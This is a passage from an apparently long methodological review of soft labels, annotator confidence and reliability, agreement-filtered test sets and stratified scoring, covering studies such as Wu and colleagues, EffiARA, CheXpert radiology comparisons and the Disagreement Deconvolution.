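In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) built soft labels from annotators' first choices (which they call primary labels), confidence ratings and second choices. They assume each item has one correct label and aim to make classifiers predict it more often. Their main dataset contains 3,221 tweets about Covid-19 vaccines. Annotators labelled the tweets as pro-vaccine, anti-vaccine, hesitant or irrelevant, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

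The method calibrates each annotator's confidence, converts each answer into a soft label, and averages the soft labels. In the researchers' worked example, with the vaccine labels standing in for their numbered classes, the calibrated confidences are 0.7 and 0.85:

| | Pro | Anti | Hesitant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: pro at 0.7, second choice hesitant | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
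| Annotator 2: anti at 0.85, no second choice | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.425 | 0.175 | 0.025 |

Annotator 1's second choice takes all the remaining probability. Annotator 2 named none, so the remaining 0.15 goes equally to the other three labels.

The annotators originally gave confidences of 0.8 and 0.7. Using these without calibration, the same steps produce an average of (0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05), and the most likely label is "pro" instead of "anti".

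It works in two steps. With k possible labels, a stated confidence c first becomes

p = c / (c + (k − 1)(1 − c))

so that with four labels, 0.8 becomes 0.57 and 0.7 becomes 0.44. This treats the rating as new evidence to weigh against a starting chance of one in four. But an annotator who reports being 80% sure has presumably taken the alternatives into account already, in which case the formula makes them look less sure than they are.

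The other step uses agreement with other annotators:

calibrated confidence = h × p / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

Here h is how often the annotator chooses a label on shared items where someone else chose it, and f is how often they choose it where nobody else did. Suppose annotator 1 chooses "pro" on 70% of the shared items that someone else labelled "pro" and on 40% of the rest. The 0.57 then rises to 0.70. If annotator 2's rates for "anti" are 73% and 10%, the 0.44 rises to 0.85, because this annotator rarely chooses "anti" when nobody else does. When there are too few shared items to estimate these rates, the method keeps the original confidence.

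Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this goes wrong when poor annotators agree with each other. It would also penalise Dev and Ewa if most people found jokes like the one about the slides offensive, although a minority opinion isn't a sign of unreliability.

The researchers trained a language model on each kind of label and tested it on items that annotators had labelled confidently and, if an item had several annotators, unanimously. They also used a second dataset, which contains 1,480 fact-checks of false Covid-19 claims in ten topics and has confidence ratings but no second choices. The scores are macro-F1, out of 100.

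| Training labels | Vaccine tweets | Fact-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| Soft label from first choices | 71.0 | 68.2 |
| Single label, weighted by confidence | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| Soft label from first choices and confidence | 73.7 | 71.1 |
| The same with second choices | 74.5 | – |
| The same with calibration | 75.2 | 70.4 |

On the vaccine tweets, each addition to the soft label raised the score, from 71.0 to 73.7, then 74.5, then 75.2. On the fact-checks, calibration lowered the score from 71.1 to 70.4. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact-check data having more labels, more confidence levels and fewer shared items, which made each annotator's rates harder to estimate.

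Using confidence to choose a better single label for the tweets raised the score from 70.2 to 73.1, more than half of the total gain, without soft labels. Pavlovic and colleagues tested whether corrected majority labels could explain the apparent benefit of soft labels on digits, and found that they explained part of it.

The evidence for second-choice labels is weaker still. They added 0.8 points when combined with confidence ratings, but without those ratings they lowered the score from 71.0 to 70.7. The test set had only 431 tweets, so 0.8 points is about three or four tweets, and the researchers report that scores varied widely between the five parts of the test set.

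The second choices also came from different people, because the original annotators had not given any. Wu and colleagues asked new annotators to suggest a second label for tweets with low confidence ratings, and collected 569 suggestions. A new annotator might have preferred the suggested label to the original one, so the extra 0.8 points could reflect a second person's opinion as much as the value of asking one person for two labels.

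The training tweets had an average of 1.25 annotations each, so at least three-quarters had a single annotator. Most of the soft labels therefore recorded one person's doubt rather than disagreement between annotators. Soft labels improved the models' calibration more clearly than their accuracy. On the tweets, expected calibration error fell from 0.237 with majority labels to 0.198 with confidence-weighted single labels and 0.107 with soft labels from first choices and confidence.

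### What is a 3 out of 5 worth?

To build a soft label from a five-point scale, researchers have to decide what probability each rating represents. Wu and colleagues counted a 5 as 1.0 and took off 0.1 for each step down, so a 3 became 0.8. Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, the paper that introduced EffiARA, used a formula that depends on the number of labels n:

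P = 1/n + (n − 1)/n × (rating − 1)/(highest rating − 1)

With three labels, a 3 out of 5 becomes 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.67.

| Rating | Wu and colleagues | EffiARA, two labels | EffiARA, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The lowest confidence rating means a pure guess in EffiARA's formula, so the annotator's first choice has no influence on the soft label. Wu and colleagues instead use a scale on which even the least confident annotator is more likely to be right than wrong.

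The choice of scale can change an item's most likely label. Suppose two annotators label a post as misinformation with a rating of 3 and give "other" as their second choice, while a third chooses "other" with a rating of 5. With the scale of Wu and colleagues, misinformation gets (0.8 + 0.8 + 0) / 3 = 0.53 and is the most likely label. With EffiARA's three-label formula, misinformation gets 0.44 and "other" is the most likely label with 0.56.

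Wu and colleagues chose each scale by trying several and keeping the one that gave the best classification results, rather than by checking how often annotators with each rating were right. On the fact-checks, a scale that fell almost to zero at the lowest rating reduced the soft-label score from 71.1 to 70.6, and from 67.7 to 66.5 when they trained only on the high-agreement items. These drops are about as large as the effect they report for second choices on the tweets.

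*SCRum-9* (2025), a multilingual dataset of reactions to rumours on social media, avoids the problem of borrowed second choices. Annotators who give a confidence of 3 or lower must name their own second choice or select "Highly Uncertain", which spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other labels. *SCRum-9* also compares voting rules with and without confidence and second choices. One rule gives the second choice a reduced weight that depends on the confidence rating.

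In *SCRum-9*, a rating of 3 means that the annotator is pretty sure of their label but thinks others may well choose a different one. Converting that rating to 0.67 or 0.8 treats a prediction about other people as if it were the annotator's own uncertainty.

### EffiARA: more items from the same hours

Having three annotators label every item shows where they disagree, but it takes three labels per item. Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues designed EffiARA to cover more items while still measuring how reliable each annotator is. Two annotators label some of the items. Each remaining item goes to one annotator, and annotators later relabel some of the items they labelled alone.

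The number of different items is

k = ρ × t × n / (2d + (1 + r)(1 − d))

where n annotators each work t hours at ρ labels an hour, d is the share of items that two people label, and r is the share of the other items that their annotator repeats. The top line is the total number of labels that the project can afford, and the bottom line is the average number of labels per item.

For their own dataset, the researchers had six annotators working ten hours each at 60 labels an hour, which gives 3,600 labels. They set d to 1/3 and r to 1/2. Each item then needs 2/3 + 3/2 × 2/3 = 5/3 labels on average, so 3,600 labels are enough for 3,600 / (5/3) = 2,160 items.

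| How the items are labelled | Items | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, once each | 720 | 1,440 |
| One annotator, once | 720 | 720 |
| One annotator, twice | 720 | 1,440 |
| Total | 2,160 | 3,600 |

Assigning three annotators to each item would have covered only 1,200 items. The drawback of EffiARA's approach is that two-thirds of its items have only one annotator's label, so nobody can tell whether others would disagree.

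Each annotator shares items with four others, which is why the design needs at least five people. By the formula, each of the 12 pairs shares 60 items. (The paper gives 80, but this would exceed the ten hours.)

Each item pairs a false claim about the war in Ukraine, taken from the fact-checking site EUvsDisinfo, with a post on X. Six computer science students decided whether the post repeated the misinformation, debunked it or did neither. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and had to give a second choice if the rating was 3 or lower. They repeated items after a two-week break. The finished dataset has 2,096 pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.58 between annotators and 0.70 between an annotator's own two passes.

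EffiARA combines the two kinds of agreement into a reliability score:

reliability = λ × self-agreement + (1 − λ) × average agreement with partners

The researchers set λ to 0.5 in the combined version and also tried each kind of agreement alone. Every annotator starts with a reliability of 1. The software calculates each annotator's score, rescales the scores to average 1, and repeats the calculation, giving more weight to agreement with reliable partners, until the scores settle. The final scores are used to weight the average of two annotators' soft labels and to determine how much each item counts in training.

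For the experiments, Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues merged "debunk" and "other" because debunks were rare. They trained TwHIN-BERT-large, a language model already trained on tweets, and Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta. The table gives macro-F1 on items where both annotators chose the same label with a confidence of at least 3.

| Training labels | TwHIN-BERT-large | Llama-3.2-1B |
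|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 0.699 | 0.738 |
| Single labels with reliability scores | 0.677 | 0.726 |
| Soft labels | 0.691 | 0.730 |
| Soft labels with reliability scores | 0.740 | 0.756 |
| Soft labels with Wu and colleagues' calibration | 0.627 | 0.638 |

The combination of soft labels and reliability scores performed best for both models. Its gain over plain single labels was significant for TwHIN-BERT-large (p = 0.008) but not for Llama (p = 0.675). The calibration method of Wu and colleagues performed worst for both. Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues had expected this, because the method needs annotators to label many of the same items and EffiARA is designed to minimise this overlap.

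The reliability scores may not have caused the gain. The combined scores ran only from 0.959 to 1.038, so the most reliable annotator counted 8% more than the least reliable. Such small differences seem unlikely to have added almost 0.05 to TwHIN-BERT-large's score, especially since the same scores made results slightly worse with single labels. The researchers also tested the significance of only the best of six reliability-weighted versions for each model, which makes a low p-value more likely to arise by chance.

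The two kinds of agreement also ranked the annotators in nearly opposite orders. The annotator who agreed most with the others (a score of 1.119) agreed least with themselves (0.824), and the one who agreed least with the others (0.891) was the most self-consistent (1.157). Averaging the two scores made all the annotators look about equally reliable. But a person can consistently misread the guidelines, so the most self-consistent annotator may not have deserved the extra credit for self-consistency.

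These experiments also don't test second choices, although the students gave their own. The merger left only two labels, so the formula gives P to the first choice and the rest to the other label. An annotator torn between "debunk" and "other" was sure the post wasn't misinformation, but the formula still gives misinformation a 25% probability if their rating was 3.

Soft labels alone did not raise macro-F1 for either model, but they reduced expected calibration error from 0.151 to 0.071 for TwHIN-BERT-large and from 0.116 to 0.093 for Llama. *Learning with Confidence* (De Vries and Thierens, 2025) reports a similar pattern. In most of its simulations, soft labels produced better classifiers even when the simulated annotators were over- or underconfident. On a real dataset with confidence scores, soft labels only matched ordinary labels at predicting the recorded label, but gave more accurate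 confidence estimates.

*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes EffiARA, which is now a Python package and a web tool. Users can supply their own rule for turning ratings and second choices into probabilities. A project on how Chinese news stories frame events used the reliability scores during annotation to identify one unreliable annotator. An existing annotator with a high score took over that person's work, and average alpha rose from 0.396 to 0.465. Replacing the person who disagrees most will nearly always raise agreement, so the increase doesn't show that the new labels were more accurate. In a descriptive project, it could mean the dataset has lost a legitimate point of view.

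### How many votes does a soft label need?

Second choices and confidence ratings are attractive because a few ordinary votes produce only a rough soft label. If people would split 62/25/13 on an item, three annotators will still all agree about 26% of the time, making the item look clear. Three annotators will also disagree about 27% of the time on an item where people would split 90/8/2, which makes that item look contested.

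In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained models on soft labels from random subsets of annotators, using the sentence pairs for which Nie, Zhou and Bansal had collected 100 labels each. Soft labels from all 100 people gave better results than majority labels, and the table shows how much of that improvement each subset achieved. One measure is how closely the model's probabilities match people's votes. The other is whether the model is more uncertain on the items that divide people.

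| Annotators per item | Matching the votes | Identifying divisive items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three annotators therefore provide most of the gain in matching the votes, but only half of the gain in identifying divisive items. Matching depends mainly on the share of the most popular label, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while identifying divisive items also depends on the smaller shares. The result was similar in a smaller experiment on judgements of chatbot safety, where three annotators provided 90% of the first gain and 62% of the second. Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so the study doesn't show whether a project should spend its money on more votes or more items.

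Kohli also tested label smoothing, which needs no extra annotation and which the dog-breed study did not test. Smoothing moves the same small amount of probability from the chosen label to the others on every item, so it can make a model less confident overall but contains no information about which items are ambiguous. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement was between 0.45 and 0.49 with label smoothing, 0.49 with majority labels, and 0.64 with soft labels from 100 people. The soft labels did not significantly improve accuracy on the majority label (77.8%, compared with 76.9%).

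When votes are few, it may be better not to average them at all. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10H in two ways. One used the soft label throughout. The other used a single annotator's vote for each image and moved on to another vote in each pass through the data. If p is the soft label and q the model's probabilities, the average loss over votes drawn from p is

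−Σ pₖ log qₖ

which is exactly the loss for the soft label, so any difference comes from the variation between passes.

With ten votes per image, the loss on the full human distribution was 0.537 when training on individual votes and 0.579 when training on soft labels. With all the votes, about 50 per image, there was no significant difference. The results for small numbers of votes are tentative because they come from only five training runs per setting, but Collins and colleagues had also got better results by training on one person's answer at a time. In their study, the loss for six detailed answers fell from 1.369 with averaging to 1.281 without it.

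None of these studies compared one group of annotators giving a single vote with another giving a first and second choice, for equal working time. Kohli's figures show what extra votes can add, and the timings from Collins and colleagues suggest that detailed answers may take longer than the votes they replace. A quick second choice, without probabilities, could still take less time than collecting extra votes on items where a few annotators are unsure.

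### Probabilities from model annotators

Researchers now use language models to label many texts, and can get a probability for each possible label at little extra cost. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested whether researchers should keep these probabilities or only the top label. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to label news sentences, online comments and protest reports. They wanted to estimate differences between groups, such as how much more often partisan news outlets print opinion than centrist ones.

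When Wang and Li used the model's output directly in place of human labels, probabilities gave smaller errors than top labels in only five of nine comparisons. In the worst case, Qwen3-32B on news sentences, the error was 16.8 percentage points with probabilities and 12.3 with top labels.

They then corrected the output with a random sample of human labels. If g is the model's probability for a label, Y is 1 or 0 according to the human label, and π is the chance that an item is in the human sample, the corrected value is

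g + (Y − g) / π

for items in the sample and g for the rest. Suppose the model gives a sentence a 0.7 chance of being opinion, a human would call it opinion, and one sentence in ten goes to a human. The value is 0.7 + 0.3 / 0.1 = 3.7 if the sentence is in the sample and 0.7 otherwise. Over many samples it averages 0.1 × 3.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1, which is the human label. The correction therefore removes the model's bias whatever g is, but a g closer to the human label makes the estimate less noisy.

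With this correction, probabilities beat top labels in all nine comparisons, reducing the error by 3% to 21%. In a more elaborate version that first learns from the sample how the model's output relates to human labels, probabilities again gave a lower error in all nine, by 0.6% to 4%. At the smaller annotation budgets that Wang and Li highlight, keeping the probabilities in this version reduced the number of human labels needed for the same precision by about 6% to 12% on news sentences and 7% to 11% on protest reports. On online comments, with 150 human labels, the reduction was 5.7% with Claude Sonnet 5, 1.5% with Qwen3-32B and almost zero with GPT-5.6 Luna.

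## Test sets filtered by confidence or agreement

Wu et al. and Cook et al. trained models on soft labels but scored them against single labels. To make those single labels trustworthy, both groups tested only on items that annotators agreed on and felt fairly sure of, though their exact rules differed.

| Dataset | Agreement | Confidence | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine tweets | two annotators, same label | both above 3 out of 5 | 431 of 3,221 |
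| Covid-19 fact-checks | all annotators, same label | above 6 on a ten-point scale | 515 of 1,480 |
| EffiARA's misinformation posts | two annotators, same first choice | both at least 3 out of 5 | 556 of 2,096 |

Too few fact-checks passed, so Wu and colleagues added some that a single annotator had labelled with very high confidence. The test items have 1.58 annotations on average, so at least 42% of them had only one annotator and could not be tested for agreement. EffiARA's rule accepts lower confidence. Its annotators had to name a second choice whenever they gave a confidence score of 3, so an item can enter the test set even if both annotators thought another label could be right.

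### Rare labels become rarer

Filters based on annotator confidence or agreement are meant to remove hard items, but they also change how common each label is. In EffiARA's dataset, misinformation is much rarer among the kept items.

| Label | Kept for testing | All other items |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 80 (14%) | 360 (23%) |
| Debunk | 29 (5%) | 117 (8%) |
| Other | 447 (80%) | 1,063 (69%) |
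| Total | 556 | 1,540 |

A model that never reports misinformation would be 86% accurate on the kept items and 77% accurate on the rest.

Most of the 1,540 other items are not disputed. They include every item that only one person labelled, and by the project's plan these make up about nine in ten of the 1,540. Having only one annotator per item can make a rare label look more common than it is. Suppose 10% of posts are misinformation and annotators are right 90% of the time on every kind of post. One annotator will label 18% of posts as misinformation, because that figure includes mistakes on the many posts that are not misinformation. Among posts where two such annotators agree, 11% are labelled as misinformation. This could explain part of EffiARA's gap, even if misinformation is no harder to label than anything else.

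A dataset with the same number of labels on every item avoids this problem. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) had five people judge whether each of 10,753 tweets was offensive. The majority label was "offensive" for 19% of the unanimous tweets, 35% of those that split four to one and 45% of those that split three to two. The researchers had oversampled difficult tweets, so they also estimated the proportions for 400,000 ordinary tweets on the same topics. By that estimate, a test set of unanimous tweets would keep 74% of the inoffensive tweets and only 30% of the offensive ones.

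The vaccine tweets show how this can affect a score. Mu, Jin and colleagues (2023) created *VaxxHesitancy* largely to study hesitant tweets, which make up 13% of the training set but only 6% of the test set, or 28 tweets. Wu and colleagues divided the test set into five parts, each with five or six hesitant tweets. Missing one more hesitant tweet in a part lowers recall for that label by about 18 percentage points, and the label counts for a quarter of macro-F1. This probably contributed to the wide variation in scores between the five parts.

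F1 changes with the class mix even when a model's error rate stays the same. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, give a formula for the expected F1 when a share m of items is positive and a model is right with probability p on both classes:

F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

If p is 0.9, the F1 for misinformation would be 0.81 on EffiARA's other items and 0.72 on the kept ones. The filter can therefore lower a score by changing the class mix while raising it by removing hard items, and readers can't tell from the final score how much each effect contributed.

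### Sixty clear comments and forty contested ones

Suppose a benchmark has 100 comments, each with two possible labels. On 60 clear comments, annotators choose the majority label 95% of the time. On the other 40, which are contested, they choose it 60% of the time. The benchmark scores each answer against the label from one annotator chosen at random.

| Who answers | All 100 | 60 clear | 40 contested |
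|---|---|---|---|
| A model that always gives the majority answer | 81% | 95% | 60% |
| Another annotator | 75% | 91% | 52% |
| A coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model scores 95% on the uncontested comments, which make up 60% of the test set, and 60% on the contested ones, so its overall score is 81% (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60%). Removing the contested comments raises its score to 95% but leaves a coin flip at 50%, so the model's lead over the coin flip grows from 31 percentage points to 45.

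The same thing happens when two models compete. If a model gives the majority answer with probability q, and annotators side with the majority with probability p, its expected score is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). The difference between two models is therefore

(q₁ − q₂) × (2p − 1)

A model that gives the majority answer ten percentage points more often than its rival will score nine points higher on the clear comments and two points higher on the contested ones. Reliably detecting the difference between the models therefore takes many more contested comments than clear ones.

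This example assumes that the filter can separate clear comments from contested ones, which is hard with few annotators. If two people label each comment and the benchmark keeps only those they agree on, about 54 clear and 21 contested comments will pass. On almost a third of those 21, both people will have chosen the minority answer. Overall, about 9% of the kept comments will have a label that most people would reject, compared with 19% if one person labels every comment and none are removed. Requiring five people to agree lowers that share to under 1% but keeps only half of the comments.

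Confidence ratings can improve the filter if annotators are less sure about the items they disagree on. In Mu and colleagues' data, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.48 across pairs of annotators for all the tweets both had labelled, and 0.72 for those labelled with a confidence of 5.

### Is it right to drop the contested items?

The main argument for filtering is that wrong answers in a benchmark lower the scores of good models. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues for reliably correct test labels. It also warns that when annotators legitimately disagree, a model can beat individual annotators by predicting the majority, which can lead to misleading claims of superhuman performance. In the example above, predicting the majority puts the model six points ahead of another annotator, and filtering only reduces that lead to 4.5 points.

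Filtering is easiest to justify when an item was written to have one answer. *HateCheck* (2020) is a set of short texts written to test particular abilities of hate speech detectors, such as recognising a slur. Five annotators checked each of its 3,901 cases, and on 22 of them fewer than four agreed with the intended label. *HateCheck* removed those 22 and every other case built from the same templates, 173 in all. Removing only the 22 would have left the test covering hatred against some groups less well than hatred against others. Few filtered benchmarks make extra removals to preserve their mix of items.

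The case against filtering is that a moderation system still has to handle the comments that the benchmark leaves out. Basile and colleagues also objected that filtering raises scores, as it would have in OffensEval 2020, a competition to detect offensive language. Leonardelli and colleagues had five people relabel 1,173 tweets from its test set. All five agreed on about 76% of the tweets, and they split three to two on 10%. The average F1 of 81 competing systems was 0.915 on the unanimous tweets, 0.817 on the four-to-one splits and 0.656 on the three-to-two splits. The researchers conclude that the high scores in the competition owed a lot to the abundance of easy tweets.

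Offensive tweets were also more common among the contested ones, so Leonardelli and colleagues ran a similar test on their own tweets with the two labels balanced. Their best classifier's score still fell from 0.860 on unanimous tweets to 0.574 on tweets that split annotators three to two, so the proportion of offensive tweets doesn't explain the drop. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) found the same trend with several other models.

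These experiments used small classifiers, but large language models also agree less with people on contested items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people and a language model scored each chatbot reply. The model's agreement with the most common human score was 0.63 where all five people had chosen that score and 0.34 where only two had. When the scores were reduced to two options, the figures were 0.93 and 0.76.

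Contested labels still contain some information about offensiveness. Leonardelli and colleagues trained a classifier only on tweets whose annotators had split three to two, and it got an F1 of 0.639. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the F1 fell to 0.505.

Benchmark makers also filter out items that are easy for models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that this tends to select items on which annotators disagree, and more so when a stronger model does the filtering. Part of such a benchmark's difficulty may therefore come from unreliable labels.

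Instead of dropping contested items, a project with a written policy can have an expert settle them. This keeps the items but does not make their labels certain. Elangovan and colleagues point out that a different adjudicator might have decided differently, and they recommend treating the ruling as one more expert's opinion. Adjudication also does not suit a project that collects people's own views.

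### Chest X-rays by level of agreement

Benchmark makers can keep every item and report a separate score for each level of agreement, or stratum. Elangovan and colleagues argue for this using a biased-coin model. If a share p of experts choose the majority label for an item, they assume that a new expert will also choose it with probability p. On items that split experts 60/40, the new expert has an expected accuracy of 60% and about a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting 80 or more right out of 100. If 90% of experts agree on each item, that chance is 99%.

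This expected accuracy is not an upper limit, as the simulations of Richie and colleagues showed.

Elangovan and colleagues tested the coin model on 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Five radiologists had judged whether each X-ray showed various conditions, and their majority vote set the gold label. Three other radiologists, who provided the human scores, averaged 63% accuracy where the first five had split three to two and 95% where the five had been unanimous, close to what the coin model predicts.

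The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, all since superseded, on nine of these conditions. The table shows the models' accuracy at spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

| First five radiologists | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 |
| Split 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 |
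| Unanimous | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% | 21 |

Gemini 3 Pro looks almost as good as a radiologist on X-rays that radiologists disagreed about, but on those where they agreed, it misses devices they all saw or reports devices none of them saw. GPT-5.1 has nearly identical scores.

Elangovan and colleagues give detecting an enlarged heart as an example of a weakness that the overall score hides. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 was 0.66 over all the X-rays, close to the radiologists' 0.68, but on unanimous X-rays it was 0.35 against their 0.70. This is weak evidence, because only six of the 162 unanimous X-rays (about 4%) showed an enlarged heart. The accuracy gap between the model and the radiologists barely changed, from 6 points overall to 7 on unanimous X-rays.

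Choosing X-rays by agreement also favours radiologists over models. If all five radiologists misread an X-ray, it counts as a clear case, and a model that reads it correctly is marked wrong. The strata are also imprecise. When 80% of radiologists would read an X-ray the same way, a panel of five will be unanimous about 33% of the time and split three to two about 26% of the time.

### Do the rankings change?

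Elangovan and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro misleadingly looks better than Gemini 3 Pro on X-rays that annotators disagreed about, while Gemini 3 Pro does better on those they labelled unanimously. When the published scores are averaged over the nine conditions, this reversal occurs in F1 but not in accuracy.

| Average score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| F1, split 3–2 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
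| F1, unanimous | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy, split 3–2 | 48% | 61% |
| Accuracy, unanimous | 63% | 85% |

The reversal comes from a single condition, a widened area around the heart. On contested X-rays, Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.05 for this condition, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without it, both models average 0.59. Disagreement between experts does not explain the result, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also led on this condition where the radiologists were unanimous (0.89 to 0.46).

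The class mix also helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave too many positive answers. It reported an enlarged heart in nearly half of the X-rays that the five radiologists had unanimously cleared. False positives lower F1 much less when positive cases are common. A model that labelled every X-ray as showing an enlarged heart would have an F1 of 0.67 on the contested X-rays, half of which are positive, and 0.07 on the unanimous ones.

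The accuracy figures fit the calculation for the 100 comments better. Gemini 3 Pro leads by 13 points on contested X-rays and 22 on unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues found a similar pattern with four older models, including Llama 3.1, on three large sets of sentence pairs labelled for entailment. On one set, the best model led the worst by 11 points where annotators had split three to two and by 20 where they were unanimous. Apart from one tie, the four models ranked in the same order on contested and unanimous pairs in all three sets. Each set had about 1,500 contested pairs, whereas some conditions had only a few dozen contested X-rays. A test set of contested items can therefore rank models correctly if it is large enough.

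Rankings can also stay the same when the labels change substantially. *Whose Gold?* (2026) studied comparisons between chatbot answers that both experts and crowdworkers had judged. On one dataset, the expert and crowd majorities picked opposite winners in 9.2% of comparisons, yet both groups ranked the six chatbots identically. This is limited evidence because there were only six chatbots. The reported interval for agreement between the two rankings is 0.867 to 1, where 0.867 corresponds to one swapped pair.

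Elangovan and colleagues recommend scoring each stratum separately whenever experts do not score highly. For yes-or-no tasks, they advise against judging a model by its overall score alone if that score is below 80%. They also ask for the number of items in each stratum, the share of positives and the number of labels per item. The enlarged-heart example shows why readers need the share of positives.

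Separate scores also let a platform weight the score for each stratum by how often it encounters such items. Leonardelli and colleagues estimated that five people would split three to two on 12% of ordinary tweets, compared with 28% of the tweets in their dataset. But this approach requires several labels per item, which rules out most of EffiARA's items. In the vaccine dataset, 352 tweets have two labels but failed the filter. Researchers could hold these tweets out of training and report a second score on them.

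### Agreed and disputed questions about TikTok posts

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, sorted questions rather than items by agreement. They used human answers to five yes-or-no questions on 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all about a German state election. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.667 for whether a post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74). It was lower for whether a post was intolerant (0.48), light entertainment (0.55) or thought-provoking entertainment (0.38).

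They tested three sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL, two early-2025 model families that can process video. For the agreed questions, they calculated F1 against the majority label. For the disputed ones, they ran each model five times and compared its share of "yes" answers with the share of annotators who said yes. They measured the gap with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the two shares, so lower is better.

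| Model and size in billions of parameters | Concerns Saxony (F1) | Intolerant (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3, 12 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3, 27 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 3 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72 | 0.84 | 0.20 |

The middle-sized Qwen model came last of the six on both agreed questions but first on intolerance, where the largest Qwen model came third. The largest model came first or joint first on the agreed questions. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that a bigger model does not necessarily reflect human disagreement better, and suggest that training models to follow instructions may make them too confident. However, the largest Qwen model also did best on both questions about entertainment, so intolerance was the only question on which it lost first place.

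The different metrics could also have produced that change. The middle-sized Qwen model had the lowest recall on both agreed questions, which suggests that it predicts yes less readily than the others. This tendency lowers F1 but would improve the Brier score if annotators considered few posts intolerant. Using the same metric on both sides of the comparison, and sorting the posts within each question by agreement, would show whether disagreement itself changes the ranking.

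*Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) also sorted questions by agreement, to compare the accuracy of answers from Ecuador and Peru. Ecuador did better overall, and by a wider margin on high-agreement questions, but Peru did better on medium-agreement ones. Keeping only the high-agreement questions would have shown a larger difference between the countries and hidden the reversal. But each agreement level contains different questions, so the reversal may come mostly from their subject matter rather than the level of agreement.

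## Adjusting scores for annotators' inconsistency

A benchmark can keep its disputed items and score a model against every annotator's label instead of the majority label. The score is then the share of annotators' labels that the model matches. But annotators changed about a quarter of their labels on disputed items in a two-week retest, so the model loses points for missing some labels that the same annotators would not give again.

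Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed a correction for annotators' inconsistency in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They consider a platform that must either remove a comment or leave it up, and ask what share of people would agree with that decision, ignoring slips. They judge the decision against each annotator's stable label, which is the label they would give most often if they labelled the item many times, attentively and without remembering their earlier answers. The flip probability, p, is the chance that a single answer differs from the stable label.

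### From changed answers to a flip probability

Nobody can observe a stable label directly, but repeated answers show how often people depart from it. Suppose an annotator answers the same yes-or-no question twice, independently. The two answers match if both are the stable label, which has probability (1 − p)², or if both are slips, which has probability p². The rate of self-disagreement, r, is therefore

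r = 1 − (1 − p)² − p² = 2p − 2p²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The equation has a second solution above one half, but people give their stable label more than half of the time by definition.

Gordon and colleagues' main example is a set of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Between four and ten people judged whether each comment was toxic, and the data include 100,696 repeated annotations. On comments where 55% to 60% of the labels were "toxic", people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time (r = 0.291). The chance that a single answer is a slip, p, is therefore about 0.176. It is smaller than r because either of the two answers could be the slip.

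### Correcting a six-to-four vote

If a share s of people have the stable label "toxic", the observed share q includes those who hold that view and report it, plus those who hold the opposite view and slip:

q = s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p

Rearranging gives s = (q − p) / (1 − 2p). If six out of ten people labelled a comment toxic, s is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) = 0.65, so the corrected split is about 65/35. Gordon and colleagues report 54% toxic and 28% non-toxic and set aside the other 18% as slips, which gives the same ratio apart from rounding.

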